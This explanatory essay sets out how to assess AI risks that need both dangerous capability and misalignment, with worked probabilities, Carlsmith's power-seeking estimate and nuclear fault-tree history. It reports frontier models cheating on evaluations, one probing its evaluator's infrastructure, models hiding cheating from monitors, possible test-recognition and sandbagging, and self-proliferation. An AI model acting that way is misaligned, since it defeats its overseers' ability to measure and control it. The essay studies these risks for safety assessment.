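# Assessing AI risks that need both misalignment and dangerous capability

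## Why ability and inclination have to be assessed together

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, pick up skills and habits in training, and their developers cannot fully predict either. Developers therefore test for both before a release. Tests of ability, which researchers call dangerous-capability evaluations, check, for example, whether the model can break into a computer network or help someone build a biological weapon. Tests of inclination, called alignment evaluations, check how the model uses its abilities, including whether it keeps to the rules of a task, reports its own work honestly, or works around attempts to shut it down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives.

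Some of the worst outcomes can happen only if a model has both the ability and the inclination to cause them. A model that could copy itself to outside servers but has no tendency to do so will stay where it is, while one that has the tendency but lacks the skill will probably fail, and its developer will probably notice. Evaluators can't work out how likely ability and inclination are to occur together from separate test results for each.

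The need to assess ability and inclination together applies most directly to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the science on AI risk, lists three conditions for this outcome. Models need capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people have to deploy the models somewhere that gives them the opportunity.

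### Hazards and affordances

Safety engineers use the word "hazard" for a state inside a system that can later lead to a loss, such as deaths or economic collapse (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The word suits AI models well because neither a skill nor a habit is yet a harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about skills, calling capabilities sources of risk and not risks in themselves.

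A *capability hazard* is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it is inclined to. A *propensity hazard* is a model's tendency to act against what its developers and users intend, whether or not it could do much damage. A *joint hazard* exists when the same model has both in the same setting. The setting matters because a model that cheats only on programming tasks and has dangerous skill only in chemistry may never show both in the same task.

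An *affordance* is access or permission that lets a model act, such as internet access or the right to change code. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances, the resources a system can reach, from permissions, its authorisation to use them. The broader definition is enough for most purposes. A customer service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, while the same model with access to cloud computing has many. Affordances can also turn a test into an incident. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents with open internet access and some safety filters off, and some of them acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

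Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems already have, or could get, the capabilities, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. Misalignment is one trigger, and they name plain malfunction as another. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a system can become hazardous even when each AI in it operates exactly as trained. An assessor who rules out catastrophes that need both misalignment and dangerous capability should therefore not assume that other kinds are ruled out too.

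### Where the pairing comes from

The current practice of testing for capability and alignment side by side dates from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. Standard evaluations at the time measured things like social bias, truthfulness and toxic language. The paper urged developers to test as well for risks on a far larger scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It divided the work into two questions: to what extent is a model capable of causing extreme harm, and to what extent does it have the propensity to do so?

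"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them offensive hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. To assess alignment, it proposes looking for behaviours such as pursuing long-term goals that no developer or user supplied, seeking power, resisting shutdown, and colluding with other AI systems against human interests. It predicts that alignment will be harder to evaluate than capability. A model's statement in a test that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

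"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also proposes a rule for combining assessments of ability and inclination. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. Deploying such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model behaves as intended. The assessor therefore starts by assuming the worst inclination and revises that assumption only as evidence of alignment comes in.

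Recent guidance still calls for assessing ability and inclination together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, recommends capability tests to find hazards and propensity tests to estimate how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs providers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

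### Three patterns

How much an alignment finding should change an assessor's view of a capability depends on who or what would intend the harm. There are three common patterns.

Some abilities matter mainly if the model is misaligned. One example from Shevlane and colleagues' list of nine capabilities is self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of the computer system it runs on, earns money (by offering online services, or through ransomware), buys cloud computing and runs further AI systems there. A model that reliably does what its developer intends will not use this skill against the developer, so most of the danger requires both the skill and misalignment. Some of it does not, because a person could instruct a model to escape, and Uuk and colleagues count autonomous replication among the properties that bear on misuse as well. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared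 in February 2026, the evidence that models had this skill was mixed. In one laboratory study, a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. In other tests, models could not reliably complete steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

Some abilities matter whatever the model's own inclinations. Help with weapons is the standard example, because a human user supplies the intent. Frontier models already surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, according to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*. Several developers have also warned that their own tests could not rule out harmful biological or chemical capabilities. How much this adds to real-world danger is less certain. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines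 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that models can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments, but that practical barriers to making a weapon remain. Researchers try to measure the difference a model makes with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without its help.

An obedient model can still cause harm, because it faithfully does what users ask, whatever their aims. Alignment evaluations help a little, since Shevlane and colleagues include among them a test of whether the model resists malicious users. But this resistance is brittle, and participants in a single large competition found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. An assessor therefore needs a second probability, the chance that a malicious person gets the model's help, and evidence that the model has no harmful goals of its own barely affects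 that estimate.

Some misaligned habits stay minor until a model's capability or access grows. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the task's explicit rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI looked for this behaviour in tests where a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated network, by hacking within set limits. All the models tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Typical attempts included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target.

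Cheating on evaluations mostly wastes the evaluators' time, but one case came closer to real damage. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way around it. It wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. AISI expects the consequences of cheating to grow with capability "even if the rate of cheating stays the same". A propensity measurement of 14.1% does not, by itself, show how much harm each instance could do.

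### The arithmetic of two hazards

Write A for "this model has the capability hazard" and B for "this model has the propensity hazard". The probability of having both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term, P(B given A), is the conditional probability that the propensity hazard is present when the capability hazard is. If learning that A is present would not change anyone's estimate of B, the two are independent. P(B given A) then equals P(B), and an assessor can multiply the two separate probabilities. Otherwise, multiplying them gives a wrong answer.

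Estimating the capability hazard and the propensity hazard separately does not establish how likely a model is to have both. Suppose an assessor puts each hazard at 10%. If the two are independent, the joint probability is 1%, but they may not be. Among 100 models that the assessor knows equally much about, ten might have the capability hazard and ten the propensity hazard. Those two groups could have no models in common, or they could be the same ten models. The joint probability can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the separate estimates cannot narrow that range.

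Whether this matters depends on how the harms combine. In another illustrative example, the harm is 0 if neither hazard is present, 1 if exactly one is, and 100 if both are. In every row of the table, each hazard has a 10% chance of being present.

| Both hazards (harm 100) | Exactly one (harm 1) | Neither (harm 0) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 1% (independent) | 18% | 81% | 1.18 |
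| 5% | 10% | 85% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 10 |

In the row for independence, the expected harm is 18% of 1 plus 1% of 100, or 0.18 + 1 = 1.18. With a joint probability of 5%, it is 0.10 + 5 = 5.1, more than four times as much, yet two teams that each report only on their own hazard would report 10% in both cases. From the top row to the bottom, the expected harm grows fiftyfold.

The overlap matters so much because the two hazards together do 100 units of harm. If they did only as much harm together as they do apart (1 + 1 = 2), the expected harm would be 0.2 in every row, and assessing them separately would lose nothing. Separate assessment is therefore good enough for estimating expected harm under a fairly exact condition, which is that the harms are additive. Catastrophes that need both ability and inclination violate this condition about as badly as possible.

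The bottom row corresponds to Shevlane and colleagues' rule of assuming misuse or misalignment wherever a model's capabilities would suffice for extreme harm. This amounts to setting P(B given A) at 100%, so the joint probability equals the probability of the capability hazard, its highest possible value. The rule is a cautious default that can be applied without knowing how the hazards depend on each other. It becomes burdensome once capable models are common, because every one counts as highly dangerous until somebody produces convincing evidence about its inclinations.

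These numbers fit self-proliferation best. For help with weapons, the harm from the capability hazard alone is far above 1, because some users are willing to supply the intent. Cheating fits the table, but a new version of a model that gains skill or access can move from "exactly one" to "both" even if its tendency to cheat stays the same.

The table also bears on where to spend effort. If the hazards are independent, halving the capability hazard from 10% to 5% reduces expected harm by about 0.1 units when the propensity hazard is 1%, by 0.54 when it is 10%, and by 2.5 when it is 50%. The same precaution prevents about 25 times as much expected harm at 50% as at 1%, so a developer cannot judge the value of restricting capability from capability tests alone. The benefit also depends on whether the hazards are independent. With the propensity hazard at 10%, removing the capability hazard altogether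 leaves an expected harm of 0.1. That is a reduction of 1.08 if the hazards were independent and of 5 if their joint probability was 5%.

Most research on AI risk has not estimated this overlap. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence in 19 studies for eight properties that matter for loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They assessed each property separately, and they list as a limitation that they did not model how the properties contribute jointly. Jackson and colleagues find that most quantitative risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified".

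### Dependence in the world and dependence in the evidence

Two different things can push the joint probability away from 1%, and they call for different remedies.

One reason to assess ability and inclination together is that either may make the other more likely, or a third factor may make both more likely. Training offers a plausible mechanism. Developers reward a model for outputs that score well, but a more capable model finds more loopholes in the scoring, and each loophole that earns a reward strengthens its tendency to look for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flawed feedback. However, across the models AISI tested, attempts to cheat did not become more frequent with capability. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, shape this behaviour considerably.

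AISI's finding is some evidence against a strong link between ability and inclination, but it rests on five models from two developers and on one kind of task. An automated monitor counted the cheating attempts, and AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. If the more capable models also hide their cheating better, as AISI thinks they may, the monitor will miss more of their attempts, and a rising trend could look flat. The question seems open, and that doesn't justify multiplying separate estimates of ability and inclination as if the two were independent.

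Affordances can also create dependence. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into higher-stakes work, with broader access and permissions. If they are right, the models most able to do harm will also tend to have the most opportunity. Dependence can also reduce risk. If a developer gave extra alignment training only to models that score high on dangerous capabilities, and the training worked, the joint probability would fall below the 1% that independence implies.

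The other kind of dependence is in the evidence, where one mistake distorts both assessments. It can arise even if ability and inclination are unrelated across models. For example, an evaluator might rely on a model's written reasoning both to confirm that it solved its tasks honestly and to judge whether it is inclined to cheat. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in this reasoning. An evaluator who misses the cheating for that reason will rate the model as more capable and better behaved than it is.

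A model's propensity to cheat can make measurements of its capability unreliable. In 2026, METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software work. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

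The mistake in that example makes the model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution about capability. A worse mistake makes both hazards look small. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model able to tell a test from real use might deliberately behave well in the test. If such a model also hides its skills there, the capability and alignment scores are both too reassuring because the model recognized the test. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

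Suppose, using the illustrative 10% figures, that an assessor gives each reassuring result a one in ten chance of being wrong. If they learned that the capability result was wrong because the model had recognised the test, they should become far less sure of the alignment result, and might put its chance of error at one in two. This link between the errors raises the probability that both results are wrong from 1% to 5%, even if ability and inclination are unrelated across models. More tests of the same kind will not lower that probability, but evidence without the same weakness can. If ability and inclination are themselves related, that calls for changes to how developers train models or what access they give them.

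The work of estimating these dependencies grows quickly with the number of conditions. Two hazards have one pairwise link, but Jackson and colleagues count ten for a risk model with five parameters and 45 for a model with ten. Bayesian networks can represent these links by diagramming which variables depend on which and attaching a table of conditional probabilities to each variable, but the tables can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex. Jackson and colleagues add that the extra quantities may be so uncertain that modelling them defeats the purpose. With only two hazards, an assessor who cannot defend any particular value for P(B given A) can take the simpler course of reporting the whole range from 0 to 10%, with the expected harm at each end.

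## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of existential risk

An assessor who wants a single figure instead of a range has to estimate the conditional probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems seek power against people's wishes, permanently disempower humanity, and so cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation). He split this scenario into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

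### The six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate model of what power over people would let it do.

| Premise (by 2070) | Mainly concerns | Probability | Product so far |
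|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | Capability | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Deployment | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Inclination | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | Inclination and deployment | 65% | 13.5% |
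| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Capability, and how well people respond | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Value of the outcome | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 4 is the chance that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage if premises 1 to 3 hold. Carlsmith says that assuming premises 2 and 3 raises his estimate for premise 4 a lot, because in such a world people are probably building systems that would misbehave, and some of them will be tempted to deploy these anyway. His appendix gives an idea of how much one premise depends on another. In a three-premise version of the argument that does not assume strong incentives, he puts the alignment premise at 35% instead of 40%.

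Capability and inclination don't each correspond to a single premise. Capability matters again in premise 5, because how far power-seeking goes depends on what the systems can do against people trying to stop them. Premise 3 comes closest to the propensity hazard, but Carlsmith counts a system as aligned for this purpose if it would not seek power on any input it would meet in use. A developer could achieve that by improving the system's objectives, limiting its capabilities or controlling its circumstances. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises, adds a separate precondition that some systems know whether they are in training or deployment. This is also a capability, and it would help a misaligned system look attractive to deploy.

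### How sensitive the product is

Doubling any one of the six probabilities doubles the answer, provided the others stay the same. If premise 3 goes from 40% to 80%, the calculation becomes

65% × 80% × 80% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 10.3%

Premises 3 and 5 have the most room to rise because they start lowest. Someone who now regards premise 1 as certain gets 7.9%, while certainty about premise 3 or premise 5 would give 12.8%. Small increases across several premises also raise the estimate. Raising the first five by 6 to 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%. Few people could confidently put their probability for any of these premises at 46% rather than 40%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

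In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. He explained the change in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Dividing the original 5% by the 65% for premise 1 gives about 8%, so his estimate implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once APS systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". Assessors can check any chain of this kind the same way, by assuming the first few premises, multiplying only the probabilities of the rest, and asking whether the result is believable.

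### What reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve agreed to make their reviews public. At the low end, the philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe, arrived at 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and thought that was a bit low. Half of the twelve gave 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more.

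This wide spread is a reason not to rely on anyone's total, but the estimates for each premise show where people disagree. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at a total of 2%. Wallace gave premise 1 only 10% and premise 4 95%, while the engineer gave premise 1 90% and premise 4 10%. Rapid progress in AI should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a great deal and the engineer's hardly at all.

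The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the premises to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises, with medians of 80%, 90% and 58%, and much lower probabilities to the last three, with medians of 25%, 5% and 40%. Their median for the overall risk was 1%. The largest relative gap is at premise 5, where his figure is eight times theirs. Carlsmith moved his estimates only slightly towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and he regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record counts for less.

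### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers doubted the method as well as the numbers. Their objection goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which argues that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total probability of a little under 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

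Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. Forecasters fail to condition each stage properly on the earlier ones, because it is hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if something surprising had already happened. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they favor middling probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the product.

Soares thinks this may explain most of Carlsmith's result. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step, six steps lead to about 1.5% and three steps to about 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimates are slight evidence for this. He reached 77% with the three-premise version but about 69% with quick guesses for all six premises, even though he was trying to avoid the problem.

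Carlsmith had listed the same worry in his report, and he made the three-premise version partly in response. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%. If the number of premises were driving the estimate, halving that number should have changed the result a lot. But he already had the six-premise answer in mind and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises wasn't driving the estimate.

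The superforecasters' numbers seem to be a better test, because the survey also asked for the overall risk. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave overall. The fallacy could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians, even if every forecaster is consistent. For example, suppose three forecasters give two premises 20% and 80%, 80% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%.

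Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman (2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that his probabilities had been conditional all along. He conceded that it is "really hard" to imagine having fully absorbed several surprises, but he still thinks that working through the steps is better than guessing the overall probability. He points out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step. That comparison offers Carlsmith limited support, since a business can check its rates against real customers and nobody can yet do that for premises 3 to 6.

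A forecaster who commented on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) defended breaking forecasts into stages on different grounds. The forecaster argued that people tend to overestimate the chance that a worrying first event will lead to something dramatic, such as an altercation leading to war, and that spelling out the steps in between corrects for this. So the method can remove one bias while adding another. Each side has at most a handful of examples, and it remains unclear which bias is larger for AI risk.

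### Routes outside the chain

Even if the conditional probabilities are exactly right, the product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound for power-seeking AI. The full risk also includes catastrophes in which at least one premise is false. For example, a developer might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Systems that fall short of his APS definition might also seek power.

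Carlsmith and Soares both mention that people could get alignment wrong even if it turns out to be fairly easy. On Carlsmith's figures, the chance that premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false is 52% × 60%, or 31.2%. If we assume, for illustration, a 5% chance of catastrophe in those cases, this would add about 1.6 percentage points and bring the total to 6.7%. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for everything his premises miss. In the discussion of the *Draft report* he was less definite, saying that scenarios with a false premise made up no more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

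Soares objects that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on a long list of conditions, while survival needs only one of them to fail. The argument could instead list three conditions that survival requires: humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offers as an example and not as his own view, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that this estimate depends on all three conditions being necessary. A competent field might succeed in less than 20 years, for instance, and every such exception raises the chance of survival.

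*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up routes can also mislead. Slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes the total far too high. Overlap between routes inflates it further. Ten routes with an illustrative 5% chance each add up to 50%, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 40% if they are independent, and only 5% if all ten always occur together. An assessor can add the probabilities directly only when no two routes can happen together.

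### Causes that raise several premises at once

Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the right probability for the route the premises describe, if each one takes full account of the premises before it. This is hardest when one underlying cause affects several premises, because that cause is not itself a premise.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI capabilities advance very quickly, leaving little time to solve alignment or learn from early accidents. In the fast case, premises 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 60%, 90% and 65%. In the slow case, they have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 15%. All of these figures are illustrative. Averaging the two cases separately for each premise gives 40%, 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's numbers, and an overall probability of 5.1%.

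The correct total is 9.0%. If premises 3 and 4 have both come true, the probability of the fast case rises from 50% to 87%, so premise 5 should get about 59% instead of 40%. For the same reason, premise 4 should get 78% instead of 65%. Carlsmith meant his figures to be conditional, and if he succeeded, they already include any such link. We can't tell from the three numbers alone whether he did. Carlsmith told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI seemed more closely tied to full disempowerment than he had allowed.

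The reviewers' estimates for different premises may also have common causes, at least in how people think. All five reviewers who gave premise 3 at least 65% also gave premise 5 at least 50%, but only two of the five who gave premise 3 a lower figure did so. A general outlook, such as pessimism about institutions, could explain this pattern even if the premises are not linked in the world. Carlsmith suspects that some of the most important links are of this sort. He sees little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when APS systems arrive, but if a pessimistic thinker's forecasts came true at several stages, he would trust that thinker more about the next.

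Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks nobody has established a version of this idea strong enough to support those arguments. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. If he is right, both premises lose their main support.

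An assessor need not cut both numbers equally. In his earlier review, Thorstad assigned 0.1% to premise 3 and 30% to premise 4. Such a gap can make sense because the estimate for premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true. If premise 3 is true, instrumental convergence is more likely to be right than it seemed beforehand.

Carlsmith's remedy for shared causes is to make them separate premises. In the illustration, working out the whole chain separately for fast and slow progress gives 17.3% and 0.6%, respectively. The average is still 9.0%, but nearly all the risk is in the fast case, so evidence about the speed of progress would change the estimate more than further work on any single premise.

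## Reactor fault trees and failures with a shared cause

Carlsmith handled shared causes by making each one a separate premise. Reactor engineers do something similar with fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of simpler failures that could produce it. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the nuclear industry adopted fault trees in the 1960s, after engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile. For half a century, debate about reactor fault trees has largely been about how to handle shared causes, which can make several safeguards fail together.

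### How a fault tree works

To build a fault tree, an engineer starts with the accident to avoid, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins the possible causes if any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins them if all of them have to happen. The engineer then looks for the causes of each failure in the same way, stopping at basic events, such as a stuck valve, for which failure data exist.

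Suppose the top event is that no emergency water reaches a reactor core. The plant has one water tank and two pumps, and either pump can deliver enough water alone. An AND gate joins the two pump failures, and an OR gate joins the result to "tank empty".

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. In this tree, the empty tank is one minimal cut set and the two pump failures together are the other. Listing the sets is useful even before anyone has estimated a probability, because a set with only one event shows where the plant has no backup.

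The engineer calculates probabilities from the bottom of the tree upward. At an AND gate, the engineer multiplies the probabilities of the events, provided they are independent. At an OR gate, the result is one minus the chance that none of the events happens, which for rare events is close to the sum of their probabilities. As an illustration, if each of the two pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed and the tank has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being empty, the AND gate gives 10⁻⁶ and the top event has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A third pump would lower that only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the tank.

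The AND gate is the weak point of the calculation, because once the first pump has failed, the chance that the second fails too may be hundreds of times larger than 1 in 1,000.

### The Reactor Safety Study

An early attempt to estimate the probability of reactor accidents was badly wrong. In 1965 a contractor told the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, that a catastrophic accident had a yearly probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The lower figure implies one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Bartel writes that the commission attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents, and gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly.

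The commission tried again in 1972, with a team of more than 50 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Their Reactor Safety Study, usually cited by its document number, WASH-1400, came out in draft in August 1974 and in final form in October 1975. It covered two reactors and put the probability of a core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one melt per 20,000 years of operation. The team laid out the possible accidents with event trees, which run forward from an initial fault such as a broken pipe. They used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. A typical fault tree had about 300 basic causes, 1,000 gates and 30,000 combinations of failures that would disable the system.

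Reviewers of the draft doubted that the team had dealt properly with dependence between failures, and the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) answers them at length. Where two systems relied on the same component, such as a water storage tank, the analysts gave it the same symbol in both trees, so that combining the trees would show it to be a single point of failure. They raised the failure rates of pumps that would have to run in the heat and radiation of an accident, and linked the failures of pumps in the same place. They also included human errors that could disable several parts at once, such as one faulty calibration affecting several sensors.

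The analysts then checked how much any shared causes they had missed could matter. For combinations that looked vulnerable, they replaced the product of the probabilities with the lowest single probability. For the two pumps in the example, this means using 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. The lowest single probability is also the upper limit that Shevlane and colleagues' rule produces for capability and propensity.

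The NRC reported that these checks changed the results very little. Single failures already dominated the risk. Of 78 accident sequences that the team examined for one reactor, 51 involved the failure of only one system or element, and the other 27 involved just six pairings of systems. This is a reasonable defence of the study's total if the team found all the important sequences. It offers little support for ignoring dependence when assessing a joint hazard in AI, where the harm by definition passes through an AND gate and dependence can change the answer a great deal.

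### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to foam insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The fire burned for seven and a half hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related, according to *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a document from the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS.

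The fire began in the cable spreading room, beneath the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. It damaged cables for safety systems and for their backups. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of them. Duplicate pumps didn't help because the fire had cut off their power and controls.

Operators shut Unit 1 down by hand and improvised with a relief valve and pumps that normally did other jobs. At its lowest, the water above the core had dropped from 201 inches to 43, and the core would have been uncovered in about another hour, according to What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire*.

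Rasmussen's team had considered large electrical fires only qualitatively in the draft. It had judged them improbable and thought that, even if one happened, features such as cable separation would probably prevent a large release of radioactivity. After the fire, the US Environmental Protection Agency told the team that the accident showed the need for a thorough examination of common-mode failures (an older and overlapping term). The team then calculated how likely the fire had been to cause a core melt. The most dangerous period began about five and a half hours into the fire, when operators lost control of the relief valves, and repairs took roughly four hours. The team put the risk of a core melt from such a fire at about 20% of the risk from all other causes. Since this was within the study's margin of error, the NRC concluded that the total risk estimate was still valid. It conceded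 that an analysis of one fire might not apply widely.

In 1977 the NRC asked a group of seven outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged fault trees and event trees sound and recommended using them more widely. But they found the treatment of common-cause failure inadequate, and they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. Fires are also hard to represent with yes-or-no branches, because they vary in size and in how soon somebody puts them out.

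Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Any shared causes the study missed would make it too low, but the study also gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had to save Browns Ferry, which would make it too high. They were certain only that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

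Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant. The study had ranked such accidents as much more important than most experts had believed. The reactor's backup pumps had failed to work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure, a near-textbook example of a common cause. Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, said decades later that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Fault trees seem more trustworthy for finding a system's weak points than for estimating absolute probabilities.

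After the Browns Ferry fire, US plants had to make it less likely that a single fire would destroy redundant safeguards. They had to separate redundant safety cables by at least 20 feet of clear space or protect them with fire barriers and active fire protection, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to put a number on dependence is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that strike all of its twins at once, and the rest happen independently. If each of two units fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

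P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 10⁻³ and the two units fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁶. If β is 0.1, shared failures alone contribute 10⁻⁴, and independent failures add less than 1% to that. The loss of both units is therefore about 100 times as likely when one failure in ten is shared as when none are.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both units fail |
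|---|---|
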